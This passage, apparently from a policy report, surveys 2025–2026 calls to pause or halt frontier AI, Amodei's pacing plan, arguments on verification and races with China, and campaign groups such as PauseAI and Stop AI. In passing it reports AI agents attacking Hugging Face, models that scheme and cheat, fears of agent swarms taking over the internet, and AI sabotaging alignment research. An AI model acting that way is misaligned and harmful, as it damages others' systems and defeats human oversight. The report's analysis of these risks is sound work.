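The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's newsletter also lists public figures ranging from Steve Bannon to Mary Robinson among the signatories.

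One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. It is stronger than the 2023 letter, since it has no end date and the conditions for lifting the prohibition might never be met. But it isn't a permanent ban, and it covers only superintelligence. Developers could go on training more capable models below that level, which the statement does not define. Someone could therefore sign it without wanting any company to change its plans this year, if they think superintelligence is decades away. But a signatory who thinks the next few training runs could produce it would have to support stopping those runs, which amounts to a halt.

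The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Only employees of companies building frontier models could sign it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

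The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools they requested were for use if slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People with very different aims could therefore sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he did not favour stopping and would fight to prevent a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

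Mowshowitz reproduces a count of names against LinkedIn staff numbers, which suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Support could be higher than these percentages, because many employees do other jobs, hadn't seen the letter or may have feared trouble with a manager. The percentages are also a poor measure of how many signatories support a halt.

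Soares thought the letter was progress but too timid. He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers gave a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others gave more than 90%. He wrote that the authorities would close it at once, and that nobody would begin a report by praising its potential to improve commuting. He would have asked for an option to stop instead of an option to "buy time". Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

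Coxon made no comparable demand when he resigned. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, complained that he had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is good evidence that he was sincere, but his resignation shows only that he no longer wanted to take part. His colleagues' replies don't call for a halt either. Those replies shocked the writer Cal Newport more than the resignation did, and he titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Many outsiders shared his reaction, because in most industries an employee who believed a product had a 10% chance of killing everyone would be expected to stop making it. Staying makes sense only if other people would make the product anyway, and less safely.

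Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026).

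Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his plan is a slowdown. It includes a full pause as the last of four possible levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026). In his second essay, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a halt, but only to one training run at one company, and Amodei presents it as an experiment, not a lasting commitment.

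Critics doubted both the plan and Amodei himself. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. These criticisms are good reasons to want laws instead of promises, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the risk or that a slower pace would fail to reduce it.

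### How fast researchers want AI to advance

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is better evidence of what AI researchers at large want than letters and resignations, which come from people who have chosen to speak. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only about 5% chose "much slower". At least 38% of respondents put a 10% chance or more on an outcome as bad as extinction, so many of them can't have wanted AI to slow down much.

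Opinion has probably moved since then. In the newer survey that Sandle described, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but because the answer combined the two, we can't tell how many want a halt. Cybernews, a commercial technology site, also polled researchers in October 2026, but only 103 of them. Even in a random sample of that size, a true figure of 50% could easily come out as 40% or 60%, and a commercial site has less reason than an academic team to worry about who didn't reply. Until someone repeats the AI Impacts question with a large sample, the safest conclusion is that support for slowing down is now common among researchers, but that nobody has measured support for a halt.

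### The argument for a halt

The argument for an international halt has five premises:

1. Without a halt, somebody will probably build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe.
3. A serious failure would be irreversible.
4. Weaker measures would not reduce the risk enough.
5. Governments could enforce a halt, and people could use the time to reduce the danger.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept much of the first premise, since they wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their advice is sensible if major effects take decades, but it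 leaves few backup options if they come sooner.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports the second premise. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter explained that alignment is difficult because developers can test whether an AI behaves well now, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Amodei disagrees with the premise, and this is probably his most important disagreement with Yudkowsky. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong.

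The third premise makes the other four urgent, and few people who worry about AI takeover dispute it. The fourth is harder to establish. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. A company could then continue dangerous work with official approval. But their colleagues' proposals for a slowdown suggest that much could be gained without a halt if the rules limited computing power instead of relying on a regulator to judge each model.

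Soares's bridge analogy makes the argument persuasive even to someone with a fairly low p(doom), because engineers would never accept a 2% chance of collapse. But the analogy doesn't support the fifth premise. Unlike closing a bridge, halting AI development could lead a rival to build something more dangerous, and officials might not be able to tell whether the halt was being observed. Most researchers who fear catastrophe but oppose a halt do so because they doubt that governments could enforce one or that it would leave the world safer.

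### Would less careful developers gain ground?

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI in September 2023. Nora Belrose, who puts the chance of AI takeover at 1%, contributed the best-known essay against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured a pause, said that serious proponents wanted an international agreement prepared in advance, not a sudden stop by a few laboratories. Belrose's objection is strong against a stop by one country but weaker against a treaty that includes all the leading countries.

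In 2026 the country people usually have in mind is China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to recover half of this by learning from American models, partly through "distillation", in which a company trains its own model on another's outputs. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the lead might hardly change.

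This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown hands victory to China, but it doesn't justify an indefinite halt by the United States alone. On the same figures, Chinese developers working only from their own resources would reach today's American level in 13 or 14 months, or sooner if they kept learning from models already released, and would then take the lead. Giving them less to copy would also matter less if American companies managed to prevent copying by other means. Anthropic says its defences have already cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them.

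Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) argues that binding safety rules would reduce the American lead much less than a halt would. He bases this on a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he thinks is equivalent to a lead of one or two years. He considers the effect of safety rules too small to matter against a lead that large.

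Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a two-country AI race, according to The New Indian Express. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leading country pauses while the trailing country sprints to overtake it. In the model, this no longer happens if the trailing country becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but it still happens if that country has fewer chips. If that is right, evidence that convinced Chinese officials of the danger would do more to bring about a halt than export controls would. Amodei puts more weight on export controls.

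### Unused computing power and a sudden jump

Belrose also warned that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. Companies would keep buying chips while forbidden to train larger models, building up unused capacity that researchers call an "overhang". When the pause ended, one of them could use all of this hardware at once and jump several generations, skipping the intermediate models from which people might have learned what was going wrong.

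The size of the jump depends on how fast the hardware accumulates. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, it would be 16 times as great after a two-year pause. If the relation in the ChinaTalk article holds here too, that increase would be equivalent to about 13 months of progress. AI would still be nearly a year behind where it would have been without the pause, but 13 months of change would happen all at once. Whether the delay justifies the sudden jump depends on how well people had used the two years.

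Resources other than chips could also accumulate. The AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies must devote all their computing power to serving customers. It warns that they might generate training data beforehand for later use, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Companies would also keep earning revenue, which they could spend on more data centres. Governments could reduce the jump by restricting chip production as well, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps after the pause. Both measures require the agreement to outlast the pause.

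### Does safety research need newer models?

Belrose's third argument was that researchers limited to GPT-4 and weaker systems would do worse alignment work, because they learn by trying ideas on capable models. Amodei held a similar view in 2023. He says that slowing down then to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not yet deceive anyone or act coherently in the world.

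He now draws the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. Current models sometimes scheme, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI agents also speed up the research, so a month of delay may allow more safety work in 2026 than it did in 2023. The AI Futures Project thinks delay will be even more valuable later, when AI systems can do more of the alignment work, so it would concentrate the slowdown then.

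A government that keeps postponing a halt until models are more useful to study could wait too long. In 2028 someone could say that the models of 2026 were also too primitive for researchers to learn much from, and the systems most useful for alignment research may be the first ones capable of sabotaging it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weak systems reveal little about much stronger ones, extra years with today's models will help less than Amodei hopes, but building stronger models to study would be worse.

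### Checking that everyone has stopped

An agreement's effectiveness depends on whether its signatories can detect cheating. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, and a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026), thinks nobody can measure the frontier properly either.

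This objection weakens the case for Amodei's speed limit more than the case for a halt. Inspectors enforcing a speed limit must decide how much an AI contributed to designing its successor, while inspectors enforcing a halt on large training runs need only establish that none is taking place. Frontier training sites are also hard to hide completely, because they need huge numbers of specialised chips, large amounts of electricity and special buildings. Inspectors would still need to get inside and find out what the chips were doing. Researchers at MIRI have found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly, given enough information about how it was run. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and check whether the numbers matched.

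A halt becomes harder to verify the longer it lasts. If algorithms keep improving, building a dangerous system will eventually take fewer chips, and inspectors will have to watch ever smaller sites. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that enforcing an indefinite pause would require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance powers. A halt that covered only companies could also leave secret military programmes developing the most advanced systems. A verified halt of a few years therefore seems much more realistic than a verified permanent ban, although no country has yet accepted the inspections that even a short halt would need.

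### The benefits lost by waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he takes the harm of delay personally. If more capable systems would find cures sooner, some people would die because of a halt on training new models, even if companies kept using existing ones for medical research.

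Whether an eighteen-month pause in AI development would save lives on balance depends heavily on the estimated risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 90 million in eighteen months. If newer AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the pause would result in 9 million more deaths. If it also reduced the probability of extinction by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, it would save an expected 320 million of the 8 billion people alive. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% and expected the same proportional reduction would count only 1.6 million lives saved, fewer than the pause would lose. Someone who also counts future generations would accept far longer delays for the same reduction in risk. Someone who doubts the promised cures would see little harm in the pause, even at a low risk estimate.

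### When an uncertain pause reduces the risk

Most of the objections above are reasons to think that a pause might leak, with some developers stopping while others carry on. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without a pause, 10% under a verified international pause and 25% under a leaky one, because the least careful developers gain ground. Nobody knows in advance which kind of pause they will get. If *q* is the probability that it is verified, the risk is

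10*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 15*q* per cent.

This is below 20% only if *q* is greater than one third.

Two researchers who accept all three figures and have the same p(doom) of 20% can still disagree about a pause. One thinks there is a 60% chance that the great powers would allow proper inspections, so she expects a pause to reduce the risk to 16% and should campaign for it. The other puts that chance at 20%, so he expects a pause to raise the risk to 22% and should oppose it. More evidence about alignment won't resolve their disagreement unless it also changes how likely they think the US and Chinese governments are to allow inspections.

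The one-third threshold also depends on the other numbers. If a verified pause would reduce the risk only to 18%, because researchers would learn little from today's models, the chance of verification would have to exceed 71%. If a leaky pause would leave the risk at 20%, because Chinese developers would have less to copy, any chance of verification would make the pause worthwhile as far as extinction is concerned.

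Under a conditional pause, developers stop only after confirming that their competitors will stop too. If verification fails, they carry on and the risk stays at 20% instead of rising to 25%. Even the pessimist, who gives verification a 20% chance of succeeding, would expect the risk to fall to 18%. He could reasonably support a conditional pause while opposing an immediate one. His main remaining worry would be that a developer passes the inspections at first and cheats after the others have stopped.

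## The groups that campaign for a halt

Stop the AI Race, a group that marches on AI companies in San Francisco, has a conditional pause as its main demand. Other halt campaigners want governments to stop development whether or not the companies agree. They differ over how long a halt should last and whether to break the law to get one. Most groups are small. PauseAI's British branch helped organise one of the largest AI protests so far, but spends only about £100,000 a year.

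| Group | Started | Main demand | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 2000; mainly advocacy since 2024 | International halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely | Books, treaty drafts, talks with policymakers |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | 2023 | Global pause on frontier development | Lawful protest, lobbying |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Long prohibition on superintelligence | Lobbying, advertising |
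| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence | Protest, including non-violent law-breaking |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025 | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, disruption of industry events |
| Stop the AI Race | By March 2026 | Promises by company heads to pause if their rivals do | Marches |

### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI is the oldest of these organisations and began as a research institute. In January 2024 its leaders announced that they no longer expected anyone's alignment research, including their own, to succeed in time. They made persuading governments to agree to an international halt their first priority, followed by public communication and then research. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed from this change, and MIRI now also employs people who study how countries could write and verify a treaty.

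Joseph Miller, director of the protest group PauseAI UK, says in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that detailed policy writing is not the group's strength and that it generally leaves draft treaties to organisations such as MIRI.

### PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. He took the idea from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and deep-learning engineer, now runs PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national chapters and gives new ones their initial funding.

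PauseAI wants an international agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems. Under the proposal Miller describes, any sufficiently large group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman system. Countries afraid of missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share. He thinks governments could enforce the agreement because so few companies can make advanced chips. Meanwhile his group supports weaker measures, such as making developers liable for harm their systems cause. As more immediate steps, Fournes suggested in 2026 asking President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and asking Britain to host a summit on one.

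The British branch spends much of its time seeking support from politicians. In August 2025 more than 60 of them signed the branch's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. A documentary screening in Parliament drew fewer. In reply to a commenter, Miller said he believed two MPs had come, along with one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff.

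PauseAI US is legally separate from the other PauseAI chapters and cooperates with them only informally. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads it. Felix de Simone, its organising director, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people can join for any reason as long as they agree with the group's proposals. He wants support from both American parties so that AI doesn't become as partisan as climate change. Elmore has said, speaking for herself, that a pause by the United States alone would be safer than none, because foreign developers would have less research to copy.

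ControlAI mostly lobbies politicians and doesn't hold demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, and became known in 2023 for hiring a blimp to fly over the Bletchley Park summit. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable success is persuading British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk. *A Narrow Path*, a plan its leaders published in 2024, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The pause requested in the 2023 letter was six months.

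### The split over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, as reported by Transformer, they did so after its leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action. Farahn Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd, similarly writes that the two men met through PauseAI and found that they both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow.

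Reichstadter had learned to protest in movements whose members often risk arrest. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington protesting the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. PauseAI's rules excluded protests that risked arrest, the method he trusted most. Fournes thinks such tactics would turn the public against the campaign and allow AI companies to dismiss its members as criminals.

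Stop AI's members soon began blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices. They have been openly hostile to much of the AI safety world. In February 2025 one of them jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker and the audience. The group has also criticised Yudkowsky, although he wants to stop the same companies. One of its most prominent supporters is Émile Torres, a leading critic of effective altruism and AI safety.

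Morgan reports that Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. That autumn the group's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He began broadening its message beyond extinction because he thought people shut down when they become too frightened. Kirchner, another founder, stormed out of a planning session in November, apparently frustrated by the softer message.

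### A conditional pause and a permanent ban

Michaël Trazzi, who organises Stop the AI Race, is a filmmaker and former AI researcher. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to support the one Reichstadter was holding outside Anthropic. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he made an early version of the group's demand by asking Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

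Stop the AI Race now asks the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Financial Express, 2026). A chief executive could meet this demand immediately by announcing the commitment.

Stop AI's demand is much harder to meet than Stop the AI Race's. Stop AI wants a binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence, which would require governments to act, and the ban would be permanent, so no later advance in alignment would end it. But the ban is narrower in that it would in principle allow better models as long as they weren't AGI, while Stop the AI Race wants to pause development of all frontier models, including those well below human level. This difference may not matter much in practice, because a developer can't be sure beforehand which training run would produce AGI.

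A person can support both demands. Reichstadter himself joined Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026, according to Futurism. Someone who wants a permanent ban can see a conditional pause as a useful first step, but many supporters of a pause would want development to resume once it was safe.

The pause the group proposes would leave existing systems in use. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says that the organisers want an international agreement that includes China. They would like researchers who now make models more capable to move to safety work or to AI built for narrower purposes.

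A precise demand can attract people who dislike general protests against technology. The novelist Robin Sloan says he joined a San Francisco march because Stop the AI Race had an objective that companies could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* similarly argues for organising around one clear demand. But Stop the AI Race has since added other demands. At its march in September 2026, the organisers also called for a global treaty limiting AI capabilities and urged San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

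### Pull the Plug

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group marches alongside halt campaigners, but its main demand is for citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would be legally binding, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Such an assembly might choose a halt, or stricter copyright rules and fewer data centres.

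Pull The Plug emphasises misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage on its website, *Let People Control AI*, and calls itself non-violent. It had about 300 members in October 2026, mostly aged between 20 and 40, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Unlike PauseAI, it encourages direct action. Shortly before the Guardian report appeared, three members disrupted a technology industry dinner at a London hotel where a senior Nvidia executive was due to speak.

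### How many people march

Two people, one of them Miller, attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). On 28 February 2026 the group marched through King's Cross with Pull the Plug and other organisations. Transformer estimated that the march had 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

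These figures are compatible, since people came and went during the day, but none is exact. Miller later called the figure of 300 "highly uncertain" because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all at once. He also wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers. That would mean about 150 people came with PauseAI, though he thinks this is slightly too low because many marchers supported both groups.

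Miller claimed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. One commenter on his post estimated that, without Pull the Plug's supporters, turnout at four protests over two and a half years had been about 20, 20, 40 and 150. Those numbers show growth but not steady doubling. Miller accepted most of the criticism and said he had not meant people to take the specific figure of seven months seriously.

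Trazzi, the organiser, reported that "nearly 200" people joined Stop the AI Race's march past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Estimates for the group's march on 11 July vary. Financial Express puts it at about 400 without saying who counted, and Hindustan Times gives the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200. Hunter (2026), a local reporter who photographed the march, wrote in *Photos* only that there were "hundreds". The July march was probably bigger than the one in March, but it is hard to say by how much.

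Stop the AI Race marched again on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Africanews reported "dozens" of marchers, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the morning gathering at about two dozen. Turnout was lower than at the July march, probably in part because the September march was on a Thursday and the July one was on a Saturday.

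The next large march for a pause in London was on 21 November, when "hundreds" walked from the BBC's offices to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). If attendance had doubled every seven months since February, about 700 people would have come, but "hundreds" could mean that many or fewer than half as many. All three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* mentioned human extinction, whereas many at the February march had talked about artists' livelihoods or the water used by data centres.

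Pull the Plug planned another national demonstration for 5 December. Some protesters had meanwhile turned to harsher methods. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on 2 December a 22-year-old man was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

### The surge in volunteers

PauseAI's record of new volunteers is the best evidence that the events of summer 2026 brought people into the movement. The Guardian reported in October that weekly sign-ups had doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week that Coxon warned AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By then PauseAI had member groups in 17 countries.

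The figures seem to come from PauseAI itself, and signing up takes far less effort than volunteering. Earlier in 2026 Miller estimated that about 20 people in Britain spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and that perhaps another 100 would fairly reliably come to an event if asked. If every new volunteer that week had been British, the number doing regular work there would have doubled even if only a small fraction of them had stayed active.

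Foot reported in a London newspaper in September that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign within days. That is far more than the Guardian's count of volunteers, so he may have been counting people who joined a mailing list or signed a petition. The Guardian's figure is the better guide to how many people might organise something.

Miller hopes to mobilize far more people than the marches or volunteer lists have drawn, either 10,000 dedicated volunteers who would contact politicians whenever those politicians dealt with AI, or a million people marching after a serious AI accident. He gave himself about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms society, rising to 50% if he had ten staff. He made these guesses in a forum discussion, when he was asking for money to hire staff.

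Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a new campaigner and astrophysics student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She suspended her studies to volunteer for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

### Researchers who join or help

Several safety researchers have moved from studying the danger to campaigning about it. Miller suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at PauseAI's first conference in June 2025 and later founded Evitable, a group that aims to inform and organise the public about large-scale risks from AI. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research decided there was now plenty of research and too few people explaining it to outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he has since appeared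 in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary on the threat from AI.

Other researchers help these groups without joining them. Stuart Russell met PauseAI's representatives in February 2026 and spoke at the conference they held in the European Parliament. In the group's press release, he said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. AI Impacts' surveys don't establish this, because their extinction questions also covered disempowerment and did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence. Researchers might well give higher estimates if asked to assume that someone would.

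Younger researchers also join marches. Aleesa Carbo, who took part in the July march in San Francisco, is a student at Johns Hopkins University and a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not change much but could encourage people to contact their representatives.

These examples show that the groups have real links to the field, but not that most safety researchers support them. Elmore once said that PauseAI US's protests were small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Relations with researchers at AI companies can be especially awkward. At the September march in San Francisco, protesters called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, which would include the safety researchers who took those jobs to reduce the risk.

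### Who pays

Pull the Plug's organisers told the Guardian that an anonymous funder in the AI industry backs the group, and the newspaper reported that technology insiders also fund several similar campaigns against AI companies. Outsiders can't judge whether this money affects what the group demands without knowing the donor's name or the amount.

When Miller appealed for donations to PauseAI UK, he said that PauseAI Global had paid all the branch's costs, about £100,000 a year, but could continue only until the end of June 2026. After that the branch would have to raise its own money. It was still organising marches in November, so it evidently found a way to continue. Its opponents can spend far more. Leading the Future, a network of American political committees whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with over $100 million, according to Transformer.

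The largest funder of AI safety work is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 it granted MIRI about $7.7 million, when the institute still mainly did technical research. In late 2025 MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations. That fund's money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. A major funder has therefore been willing to support open advocacy for a halt, at least by an institute with a long research record.

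Relations between campaigners and Coefficient Giving are worse. ControlAI's published plan for influencing governments includes more than 500 words of criticism of the funder. Transformer, which reports this, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. ControlAI's complaints don't show how Coefficient Giving decides whom to support. According to PauseAI's essay on building a movement, many people in AI safety doubt that a popular campaign does as much good as other work. That could make funders hesitate, but it is a campaign group's description of its critics, not a funder's account of its decisions. PauseAI UK's past dependence on PauseAI Global doesn't show that large funders had turned it down, because it didn't ask for donations of its own until 2026.

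## How campaigns affect the public, politicians and possible allies

People who doubt that a popular campaign for a halt does much good often also fear it does harm. A campaign could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. It could also change which dangers the public notices, bring in allies with other goals, or give opponents an easy way to discredit modest rules.

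Experiments on climate and animal rights protest suggest that radical tactics slightly help moderates, but most AI campaigners avoid such tactics. Warnings of extinction don't seem to make people care less about AI's present harms, though other messages are better at getting people to act. There is still no good causal evidence on how AI protests affect public opinion or politicians' votes.

### Do radicals make moderates look better?

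The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderate wing. The effect is positive when the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, and negative when people judge the whole movement by its radicals. According to Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984. He argued that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations in the 1960s because more radical ones existed. It is hard to establish cause from histories like this, since radicals may turn to drastic tactics when moderates are already gaining support.

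In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Their 1,116 participants first read about an invented animal rights group. Its demands were moderate (better conditions on farms and less meat-eating) or radical (no use of animals for food). Its tactics were also moderate (marches and teach-ins) or radical (blocking traffic, dousing streets with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,656 people and two climate groups, and the radical tactics were damaging property and throwing stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel employees.

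| The first group's demands and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Across both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Each gain is about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radicals by about four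 times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI make radical demands by lawful means, which puts them in the third row of the table. Support for the moderates was slightly higher there than in the first row, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. These experiments give little support to campaigners who argue that demanding a ban makes audits or licences look modest to the public, although a legislator comparing two bills might react differently.

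Stop AI combines a radical demand with law-breaking, as in the fourth row. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 when their demands were radical too. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but in both experiments the moderates benefited less in the condition most like Stop AI.

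Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to notice. To look for the effect in ordinary life, Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

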